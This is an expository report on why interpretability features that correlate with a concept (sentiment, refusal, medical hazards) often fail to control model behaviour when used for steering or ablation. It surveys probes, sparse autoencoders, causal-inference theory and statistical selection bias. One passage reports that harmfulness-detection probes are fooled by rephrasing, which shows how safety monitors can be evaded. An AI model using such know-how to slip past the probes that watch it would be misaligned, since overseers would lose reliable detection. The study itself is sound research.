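# Why features that correlate with a concept often fail to control it

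## Detecting a concept and controlling it

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, the network computes long vectors of numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers study. Researchers often look for a part of the activations that rises and falls with a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the harmfulness of a request, and then amplify or remove that part to try to change what the model does. Finding such a part has become fairly easy, but using it to change behaviour is harder because the intervention often does little, has unwanted effects, or makes the behaviour worse.

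### How a transformer carries a concept

Take the prompt "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used prompts of this form to find out how a model gets from "incredible" to a next word such as "great". The models were transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, whose units (heads) bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position alone. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) writes the update of the stream $h$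 at layer $\ell$ as

$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}(u^{(\ell)}).$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that each part's output can influence any later part, however many layers lie between them, because each part only adds to the stream.

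In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the film-review task to nine attention heads. Some heads pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb and write it into the residual stream at the last "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Others copy it from all these positions to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept, here sentiment. If $d$ is a direction of length one and $h$ is the activation at a token, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The simplest way to compute $d$ is the difference in means, which is the average activation over positive examples $P$ minus the average over negative examples $N$.

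$$d_{\mathrm{MD}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n$$

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the concept from the activations. A logistic regression probe outputs $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$ for an activation vector $h$, and its weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the direction. The two methods can give very similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, their sentiment directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%.

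A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $z_f$ is the activity of feature $f$ (zero for most features on any given token), and $d_f$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when it is active. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used public SAEs with 131,072 features at a single layer. To find a sentiment feature, a researcher runs favourable and unfavourable texts through the model and keeps the features whose activity best separates them. With that many candidates, some will separate a small set of texts by chance. All of these methods choose a feature by how its activity varies with a label, without changing the model's computation.

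### Intervening on the activations

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues started with a glowing review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The completions became steadily more negative but stayed coherent.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Directional ablation removes only the part along one direction, $h \leftarrow h - (d\cdot h)\,d$. The same team did this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B, on film reviews that the model had classified correctly, and accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

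Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model produces on a different input. The experimenter runs the model on "This movie was great", stores the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" and swaps in one stored activation. If the output turns favourable, the model's prediction depends on the activation at that location. Directional patching replaces only the activation's component along $d$.

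Probe scores and patching scores measure different things. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, explains the difference using refusal, where $y$ records whether the model declines a request. Observation gives $p(y \mid h)$, the chance of refusal when the activations happen to take the value $h$. Intervention gives $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the chance of refusal when an experimenter sets the activations to $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the computation run. An accurate probe shows that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, but it does not determine $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$.

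Researchers know that a feature can correlate with a concept without controlling it, but their wording often implies more control than they have shown. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the experiments supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

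### Tracking a concept without driving the behaviour

A feature can predict an output without controlling it when both have a common cause. In the refusal example, an earlier layer may encode another concept that produces both the activations under study and the refusal. Similarly, suppose an early layer encodes a one-star rating at the top of a review, and this shifts a later vector towards "negative" and separately raises the logit for "terrible". The later vector would predict the model's output very well, but editing it would not change that output.

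A feature may also respond to a surface cue that usually accompanies the concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on data like the training data. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that a request to make a bomb became "How to make a bread". In the worst case, the probe classified only 8% of these harmless rewrites correctly. Removing the typical phrasing as well brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding a classification instruction to the prompt makes the readout transfer better to new data, but does not claim that the probe then detects harmfulness itself. SAE features have the same weakness.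 In one of the searches that Tan and colleagues recorded, a candidate "cat" feature was more active on "Copycat killer" (44) than on sentences about cats (33).

Finally, the stream may contain information that later layers never use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, where tense cannot help with the task, and others on an equal amount of mixed data. For one architecture, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense models and 82.9% from the mixed-data models. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy dropped to around 61%.

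Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe decodes the total count with over 90% accuracy from the activations of image patches that contain objects, yet swapping those activations for ones from an image with a different count does not change the answer. They tentatively suggest that the position from which the model answers has already collected the information needed for the answer by then. In the middle layers, probes recover the count poorly from the object patches, but swapping those activations changes the answer. Selecting activations by how well a probe decodes the concept can therefore also miss ones that affect the output.

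*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studies small transformers trained to take a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$ and report the digit $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$. A probe at the token for $D$ recovers the intermediate quantity $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96, but the output positions use only the digit position from that token. The probe result by itself would suggest that the network computes the answer step by step. Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output positions receive from the token with values from another problem. If the other problem differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, every answer stayed the same. If it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other problem. Probes also recovered these quantities to a substantial degree from the networks before any training, so part of the high score does not reflect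 what the networks learned.

Experiments seldom fully establish that a model never reads a feature. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that small transformers encode how deeply a bracket is nested and how far it is from its partner. Removing those directions from the residual stream had almost no effect, while cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening bracket made accuracy collapse. But further tests indicated that the encoded quantities help determine where that attention goes, so the model may still use them by a route that the ablation left intact.

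### What counts as control

A feature controls a behaviour if intervening on it changes that behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than intervening on a random direction of equal size does. The effect must hold on inputs that were not used to choose the feature, and the model must still write fluently and follow its instructions. Experiments that omit any of these conditions can make a feature look more useful than it is.

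A direction found by a probe can lose most of its influence on a new kind of text. Tigges and colleagues patched along the probe's sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B. This reversed the model's preferred answer in 86.4% of cases on their template reviews, which used words held back from training, but in only 16.8% of cases on real film reviews. On the real reviews, patching along a random direction reversed the answer in 0.6% of cases, and a direction they had trained to change the output when patched reversed it in 53.5%. The probe's direction therefore had far more influence than a random one, but less than a third as much as the trained direction.

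The random baseline is needed because any sizeable intervention disturbs a model, and some disturbances happen to help. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a medical language model notice emergencies in patient messages by adjusting the internal concepts most associated with each hazard. Of the strengths they tried, switching those concepts off worked best, although the concepts' labels would suggest strengthening them. This recovered 17 of 85 missed emergencies, while switching off random concepts recovered 26.

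Tan and colleagues build the baseline into their score. An automated judge rates from 0 to 4 how far a text expresses the target concept, and the steering score is

$$100 \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\mathrm{feature}} - \max(T_{\mathrm{none}},\, T_{\mathrm{random}})}{4}\right),$$

where $T$ is the average rating with the feature, with no intervention, and with a random direction of the same length. The judge rates instruction-following and breakdown of the text separately, and those ratings matter. One AI agent in the study chose a broader feature for property listings than its rivals did. It steered more strongly, but the share of degenerate texts was 52.5%, against 32.5%.

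### Alarms and levers

A feature that only correlates with a concept can be enough for monitoring a model, provided the correlation holds on the inputs the monitor will receive, but correcting the model requires a feature that its behaviour depends on. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its results by the actions they make possible. It says interventions should beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, generalise to new settings, and leave other capabilities unharmed.

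Basu and colleagues could detect hazards accurately from a model's activations, but had much less success correcting its answers by changing those activations. They gave 400 medical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, which flagged 65 of the 144 hazards in its answers. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2% (the chance that a random hazardous case scores above a random harmless one). The team then found 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards and held the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards that the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 misses. The result is limited evidence about SAEs in general, because clamping random features also changed nothing, and this SAE, which the team trained on only those 400 cases, was hardly sparse, with about 1,455 features active per token. The team also tried a steering vector,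 computed by subtracting the activations for missed hazards from those for caught ones. At its highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. Even this result may be optimistic, since the vector came from the same cases.

The gap between detection and control also appears when the search is more careful. Tan and colleagues had ten AI agents look for SAE features for 20 concepts and compared their choices with features that human experts had selected. The best agent scored 92.91 on separating texts with the concept from texts without it, while the experts' features scored 98.92. The best agent score on steering was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features.

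Detection and control do sometimes go together. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that marks the language of a text reliably changes the language in which the model writes, though removing it does not erase language identity completely. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of how well activations separate are strong predictors of steering success, for one steering method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, counts sentiment, refusal and truthfulness among the properties that linear directions can influence, and adds that the effects depend heavily on layer, strength and prompt. What needs explaining, then, is why a correlation carries over to control in some cases and fails in others. The main candidates are these:

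- Many different mechanisms can produce the same observed activations, so observation alone may not determine what an intervention will do.
- A search through thousands of features can select some whose match with the label is accidental.
- The model may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy leaves the others in use.
- Later components may compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair.
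- The direction that detects a concept best may differ from the one that moves the behaviour, as in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), where a direction that identifies invented entities perfectly barely steers the model.
- Later layers may respond only weakly to the chosen direction: in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), confining probes to directions with a large downstream effect improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, with little loss of detection.
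- Researchers may rank features by the inputs that activate them when they need features that change the output.

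## What observed activations can say about an intervention

A researcher can choose a feature by correlation using only records of ordinary runs, which contain the model's activations on a set of prompts and a label or output for each. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such records do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Adding prompts does not help if none of them varies the activations in the way the intervention will. They also derive an exact formula for the error in using a linear probe to predict the effect of an edit.

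### The effect of an edit

Let $H$ be the activations at one layer across all token positions, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The later layers compute $F$ from $H$. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. A steering edit is the same on every prompt, but an edit that sets a feature to zero is large on prompts where the feature is very active and zero where the feature is inactive.

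The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of $H$. The dot product of edit and gradient is therefore the change that the edit would cause if the output responded in a straight line. Guo and colleagues average this over prompts and call the result the attribution of the intervention:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Suppose the output rises by 0.2 per unit along some direction on half the prompts and falls by 0.1 per unit on the other half. The average slope is 0.05, so the attribution for steering by two units is 0.1.

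A probe gives a competing prediction of an edit's effect. The probe is a regression line that predicts the output from the feature's score, and its slope $\beta$ is the difference in output associated with one extra unit of score across the natural prompts. If an edit raises the score by $k$ on average, the line predicts that the output will change by $\rho = k\beta$. A correlation or a difference between class averages differs from this slope only in scale, so researchers who use either one to predict effects will have the same problems as with $\rho$.

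### Two models that agree on every prompt

Suppose two prompts produce the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and a model's later layers output the first coordinate, $x_1$. The outputs are 1 and 3. A second model has the same early layers, but its later layers output $x_1 + t\,x_2$ for some number $t$. Its outputs are also 1 and 3, because the second coordinate is zero on both prompts. Any probe, correlation or significance test on these data therefore gives the same result for both models. But adding one unit to the second coordinate leaves the first model's output unchanged and changes the second model's output by $t$, which could be 10 or −10.

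The general proof has the same shape. Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build from differences between the activations that natural prompts produce. Pick a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to all of $V$, pick one natural activation $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1).$$

For any natural activation $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ equals $F$. The two functions can differ at other activations, because the gradient of $F_\zeta$ is the gradient of $F$ plus $\zeta$ everywhere. If $\bar u$ is the average edit, the attribution therefore changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \bar u\cdot\zeta$. When $\bar u$ has a component outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this sum any number, so the records determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

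The result also holds for large edits, because their true effect shifts by the same $\bar u\cdot\zeta$. Assuming that the output responds smoothly does not avoid the result, because the added term is linear and adds no curvature.

The practical importance of this depends on how much of a typical edit lies outside $V$. A set of $n$ prompts spans at most $n - 1$ directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each position. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group, and nearly all of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions the group spanned. Much of this is because the groups were small, and a larger sample would cover more directions. But some directions stay unexplored however large the sample is. If all the prompts open with the same template, the activations over those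 opening words are always the same, so we can't learn from natural prompts what changing them would do.

### A perfect probe on a coordinate that does nothing

A coordinate that varies a great deal can also mislead if it always varies together with another. In the paper's smallest example, two coordinates are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the output depends only on the second, $F(x) = x_2$, while the probe reads the first.

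On natural prompts, the output always equals the first coordinate, so the probe predicts it without error. The probe's slope is the covariance of the coordinate and the output divided by the variance of the coordinate, or $\mathrm{Var}(X)/\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$. If this slope were the causal effect, adding one unit to the first coordinate would raise the output by 1. But the gradient of $F$ is $(0, 1)$ and the edit is $(1, 0)$, so the attribution is $1\times 0 + 0\times 1 = 0$. Because $F$ is linear, the true effect of an edit of any size in this direction is also zero. For example, moving the activation from $(1, 1)$ to $(6, 1)$ leaves the output at 1.

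A probe on the second coordinate would have had the same slope and the same perfect fit, but steering that coordinate by one unit does raise the output by 1. No score computed from natural prompts can distinguish the two coordinates. Steering along $(1, 1)$ also works, although only the second component affects the output. A difference in means would return this direction, since examples with a high $X$ are higher on both coordinates.

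A vector can steer successfully even if part of it has no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general version. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the later layers' response to a small change in the activations, and let $v_0$ be any vector with $Jv_0 = 0$. In the linear approximation, steering with $v$ and steering with $v + v_0$ then have the same effect. In the example, $(0, 1)$ and $(5, 1)$ steer equally well. Even with a complete record of how the outputs respond to steering, we could not single out one vector as the model's representation of the concept.

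### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers face a closely related problem. They train classifiers on signals from many channels, such as the electrodes of an EEG cap, but the largest weights don't reliably mark where the brain activity of interest occurs. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why by distinguishing filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels, and a pattern is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A classifier's weights are a filter, so they have to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal.

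Suppose one channel records the signal plus the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. If the signal is 2 and the heartbeat is 5, the channels read 7 and 5, and subtracting the second from the first recovers the 2. The best weights are therefore $(1, -1)$, so the second channel gets an equally large weight even though it contains no signal.

It can get more. In the numerical example that Haufe and colleagues use, the data come from two classes with averages $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first channel differs between them. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier weights the channels in the ratio 1 to 2, in favour of the channel that contains nothing but noise. The reason is that the two noises tend to have opposite signs, so adding twice the second channel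 to the first cancels much of the disturbance:

$$1.02 + 2\times 2\times(-0.30) + 4\times 0.15 = 0.42$$

The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42 while the gap between the classes stays the same, so the correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from a filter $w$ to its pattern $a$. One multiplies by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, and divides by the variance of the extracted signal:

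$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

In the example, the difference between the classes adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of the first channel, which makes

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the extracted signal is also 2.67, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The noise channel has dropped out.

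For a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label. With two classes, this pattern points along the difference in means. The weights of a linear probe are therefore a filter, while the difference-in-means direction is a pattern, although both are standard ways of getting a direction from labelled activations. The two directions can be nearly the same, as the sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small were, but they don't have to be.

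The choice of direction can matter a lot for steering. Adding the difference in means, $(3, 0)$, turns a typical member of the negative class into a typical member of the positive class. A vector of the same length along the filter is about $(1.34, 2.68)$. Adding it moves the first channel less than half of the way and shifts the second by almost seven standard deviations of its noise, to values that would almost never occur in natural data.

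A pattern is still only a correlation. It shows where a signal is visible, which may include places that have no influence on the behaviour. In the $(X, X)$ example, the pattern is $(1, 1)$ although the output does not depend on the first coordinate. Haufe and colleagues note that their method cannot separate brain processes that vary together. They add that experimenters who set the brain activity themselves and study its effect on behaviour need a model that runs from the activity to the behaviour. The same applies to researchers who steer language models, because they set the activations and study the effect on the model's behaviour.

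### Three sources of error in the probe's forecast

Guo and colleagues turn these observations into an identity. The gap between what the probe implies and the attribution is always the sum of three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The term $s$, called the Stein residual, comes from curvature. A regression line measures the difference in output between prompts that lie far apart, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. Let the activation be −1 or 1 with equal chance, and let the output be its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the cube has a slope of 3 at both, so the probe predicts an effect of 1 for a unit of steering whose attribution is 3. The probe can also overestimate the attribution. Suppose film reviews are all glowing or damning, with a sentiment score of 3 or −3, and the model's output is $\tanh(x)$, which levels off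 at both ends. The line between the two groups has a slope of about 0.33, while the local slope is about 0.01 because the output is already close to its limit for every review. The attribution is then about 3% of the effect the probe predicts.

The omitted-variable term $c$ covers everything that varies with the probe's score on natural prompts but that the intervention doesn't change. If $v$ is the activation pattern that varies with the score, scaled to match the edit $\bar u$, and $\gamma$ is the average gradient, then $c = (v - \bar u)\cdot\gamma$. In the $(X, X)$ example, the pattern is $(1, 1)$ and the edit is $(1, 0)$. The difference, $(0, 1)$, lies along the coordinate that the output depends on, so $c$ accounts for the whole gap.

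Probes often read only the last token of a prompt, which can produce the same error. Suppose a feature responds to a country's name near the beginning and is always inactive at the end. Ablating it changes nothing the probe reads, so the effect estimated from the probe is exactly zero, even if the model's answer depends entirely on that feature.

The identity also implies that the omitted-variable term disappears when the edit is the pattern itself, applied at every position where the pattern is present. Such an edit moves everything that normally moves with the score, including whatever the output really depends on. This is an argument for steering with a difference in means rather than with probe weights, but it is also a reason to expect side effects, because the edit also moves irrelevant features that normally accompany the concept.

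The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but it can be nonzero for ablation, where the edit varies. Suppose a feature is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the others, and the output is $x^2/4$, which gives 0 and 1. The probe has a slope of 1/2. Ablation subtracts 1 from the feature on average, so the probe implies a change of −1/2. The gradient is 0 where the feature is 0 and 1 where the feature is 2, so the attribution is $(0\times 0 + (-2)\times 1)/2 = -1$. The probe's estimate is only half the attribution because the edit is large on the prompts where the output is sensitive.

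SAE features are prone to this error because most of them are rarely active. A feature that is active on one prompt in a hundred, always at the same strength, has a standard deviation about ten times its mean. If the model's sensitivity to the feature has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and its correlation with the feature's activity is only 0.3, the covariance contributes about three times as much to the attribution as the product of the means. A sarcasm feature could behave like this if the model's output depended on it only in the few reviews that are sarcastic. Multiplying its mean activity by the model's mean sensitivity to it would then make it look negligible.

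The identity also gives conditions under which a correlation is good enough. The probe's forecast equals the attribution if the edit has a fixed size and matches the pattern, and the output responds linearly. The output need not be linear if the activations are normally distributed and vary in every direction. In that case, a regression on all the coordinates at once recovers the average gradient exactly from observation alone. A finite set of prompts never meets this condition perfectly, and in the models that Guo and colleagues tested, attribution fell far short of the probe's forecast. The median attribution of the features they had selected was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model.

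### The causal hierarchy

The paper by Joshi and colleagues, which supplied the earlier example of refusal, uses causal inference theory to argue for the same conclusion. It places observation on the lowest rung of a ladder, intervention on the next, and counterfactual questions at the top. Counterfactual questions concern one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a given prompt, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

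Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for all the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Researchers can answer a question from that evidence only if every hypothesis in the class gives the same answer. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at a filing and weighing it cannot show whether it is magnetised, so both hypotheses remain in the class until a researcher tests it with a magnet. Similarly, an accurate refusal probe cannot distinguish activations that cause the refusal from activations that merely share a cause with it.

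Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the example generalizes. For any causal system, there is another with the same observed frequencies but different responses to intervention. One way to build such a system is to let a single hidden variable set all the others. Suppose that $X$ is the result of a coin toss and $Y$ copies $X$, so both are 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time. If a hidden coin instead sets $X$ and $Y$ directly to the same value, the frequencies are identical. But when an experimenter forces $X$ to be 1, $Y$ is 1 every time in the copying system and only half of the time in the other. Inferring counterfactuals from experiments is nearly as hard. In some systems, experimental results determine the answer to every counterfactual question, but the chance of drawing such a system at random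 is zero under any smooth distribution.

Guo and colleagues prove a narrower theorem that is more troubling in one respect, because the effect of an intervention remains undetermined even without hidden common causes. Their setup rules these out because $H$ contains all the information that the later layers receive. The effect is undetermined because activations from natural prompts don't vary in some directions.

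Interventions do not support every claim either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector which reliably shifts a model towards refusal lets researchers control refusal under the tested conditions, but does not show that the model itself computes with that vector. The vector might combine several concepts, or work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. In their survey of claims from interpretability papers, overreach from interventions was more common than overreach from correlation alone. Of 185 scorable claims, 76 were one rung too high, typically because a paper described an intervention as having found the mechanism, and 23 were two rungs too high, typically because a paper took a probing result to show what a model encodes. These counts are rough because language models assigned the ratings, under human supervision, and seven of the models agreed only moderately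 with one another.

### What the theorems leave open

The non-identification result depends on which alternative responses we allow. It assumes that if $F$ is a possible response, then $F$ plus any straight-line function is possible too. This is strictly false of transformers, because they rescale their activations before computing the scores for the next token, which keeps log-probabilities within fixed bounds, whereas a straight line grows forever. A network could still behave like $F_\zeta$ over the range of edits that anyone would try, so the objection probably has little practical force. But a researcher who could justify a much narrower class of responses might be able to infer more from observation. For any finite set of prompts, some curved function is zero at every observed activation and has any chosen slopes there. If the class is widened to include such functions, no finite amount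 of data can determine the effect of an edit.

Researchers who have a model's weights do not need to infer its response to an intervention from observed activations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, and that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can find the effects of an intervention by simulating it. Neuroscientists and economists can rarely do this, but a language model's weights completely describe its mechanism. One backward pass, the standard computation of gradients, gives $\nabla F$ for a prompt. A dot product for each feature then gives its attribution, even in an SAE with 131,072 features. The theorems therefore count against selecting features by correlation alone, but they give no reason to doubt that good features for control exist.

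Having the weights also weakens Joshi and colleagues' claim that counterfactual statements are largely beyond verification. A researcher can keep the prompt and any random choices fixed, change one activation, and rerun the model to see what it would have done. Counterfactuals about a concept such as honesty are still hard to verify, because the network has no labelled variable for honesty that a researcher could change while holding everything else fixed.

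The attribution is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for small edits but can be badly wrong for large ones. In the ablation example above, the feature's value falls from 2 to 0 on half the prompts, and the output on those prompts falls from 1 to 0. The true average effect is therefore −1/2, as the probe predicted, while the attribution of −1 is twice as large. In the confident film-review model, adding 6 to the sentiment score turns every damning review into a glowing one and raises the average output by about 1.0. The attribution predicts 0.06 and the probe predicts 2.0. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most features. A gradient can narrow the list of candidate features, but because useful steering often requires strong edits, only testing an edit at its intended strength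 shows its effect.

An attribution also applies only to the output it was computed for. A feature can have a large attribution for the log-probability of "great", and intervening on it can still badly damage the fluency of the text that follows.

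## Choosing a few features out of thousands

So far, this report has treated the correlation between a feature and a label as known. Researchers actually estimate it from a limited set of prompts, for thousands of features at once, and keep the few features with the highest values. Some of those values are high by chance. Statistical corrections can remove most of the features selected by chance, but not the ones that respond to something that merely accompanies the concept.

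### The largest of 16,384 chance correlations

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, a common size, and none of them is related to whether a review is positive. A researcher runs 100 labelled reviews through the model and computes each feature's correlation with the label. The usual test counts a correlation as significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. On average, 0.05 × 16,384 ≈ 819 of these unrelated features would pass.

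The strongest of them can look impressive. When a feature and a label are unrelated, their correlation $r$ over $n$ prompts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\sqrt{n}\,r$ behaves roughly like a standard normal variable $Z$. The largest of 16,384 such values lies near the point $t$ that a single one exceeds with probability 1/16,384:

$$P(|Z| > t) = \frac{1}{16{,}384} \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx 4.0, \qquad r_{\max} \approx \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4.0}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.40$$

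With 10,000 prompts, $t$ stays the same and $\sqrt{n}$ rises to 100, so the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.04. Dictionary size matters much less. With 100 prompts, an SAE with eight times as many features (131,072) raises the largest chance correlation only from 0.40 to 0.45.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) proves the general result behind this estimate, including for combinations of features, which matter when a researcher builds a probe from the best few. For the best $s$ of $p$ features, the squared correlation that arises by chance, multiplied by the number of prompts $n$, behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest of $p$ squared normal variables. With 1,000 prompts, the best single feature reaches a correlation of about 0.13 by chance, and the best five together reach about 0.27.

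The simple formula assumes that the features vary independently, that their values have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that the sample is large. SAE features break the first assumption because many of them overlap in meaning. Searching through near-duplicates gives fewer independent chances of finding a high correlation, so the largest chance correlation tends to be lower. The overlap doesn't change the average of 819 false positives, but the actual number can vary widely from one label to the next. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, strong correlations among half of the variables changed the distribution of the maximum correlation only slightly.

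Sparse features depart further from the formula. Suppose a feature is active on only five of the 100 prompts, equally strongly on each, and half of the prompts are positive. Its correlation with the label cannot exceed $\sqrt{5/95} \approx 0.23$, so it will never top the ranking. But for about 56 of every 1,000 such features, all five prompts will have the same label by chance, making the feature look perfectly selective. A researcher who ranks features by how exclusively they respond to the concept will find these first.

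### The winner's curse

The search also exaggerates real associations, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a feature's true correlation with the label is 0.3, and the researcher keeps only features that score above 0.4 on 100 prompts. This feature passes about 13% of the time, when chance pushes its score up, and its average score is then about 0.44. On new prompts its score will fall back to 0.3, and the scores of features that passed by luck alone will fall to zero.

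The exaggeration grows when researchers fit a model to the features they have chosen and report its fit on the same data. Fan and colleagues, for example, predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard method selected 25 of these, and predictions from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. With only 90 people, the best 25 of 47,292 measurements could reach a correlation far above zero even if none were related to the gene, so the 0.92 should be compared with that correlation.

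Choosing features by steering score instead of correlation has the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests 20 features at each of five layers, and each feature at five strengths, for a total of 500 settings. If none of them has an effect and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best setting will appear to improve the behaviour by about 9 points. The inflation is smaller if the researcher tests every setting on the same prompts, because the errors are then correlated. A single random direction is not a fair baseline for the best setting. The researcher needs to either put random directions through the same search or test the best setting again on new prompts.

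### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to choose features on one part of the data and measure them on another. The two parts must not contain near-copies of the same example, because a coincidence in one copy would recur in the other. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the SAE features of a visual concept, therefore keeps all patches of an image on the same side of the split. For language models, tokens from the same document should likewise be kept together, as should prompts from the same template.

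*ESSI* sets aside 20% of the images and uses them to choose how many features to keep, taking the smallest number whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. Because this choice depends on the held-out images, an unbiased estimate of the final probe's accuracy would need a third set.

Another remedy is to shuffle the labels, which shows how large a correlation the same search finds by chance. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, recomputes all 16,384 correlations and records the largest. After 1,000 repetitions, the researcher keeps only features whose correlation with the real labels exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. In the example with 100 prompts, the cutoff would be about 0.45. This method doesn't assume that activations are normally distributed or that features are independent of each other, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations.

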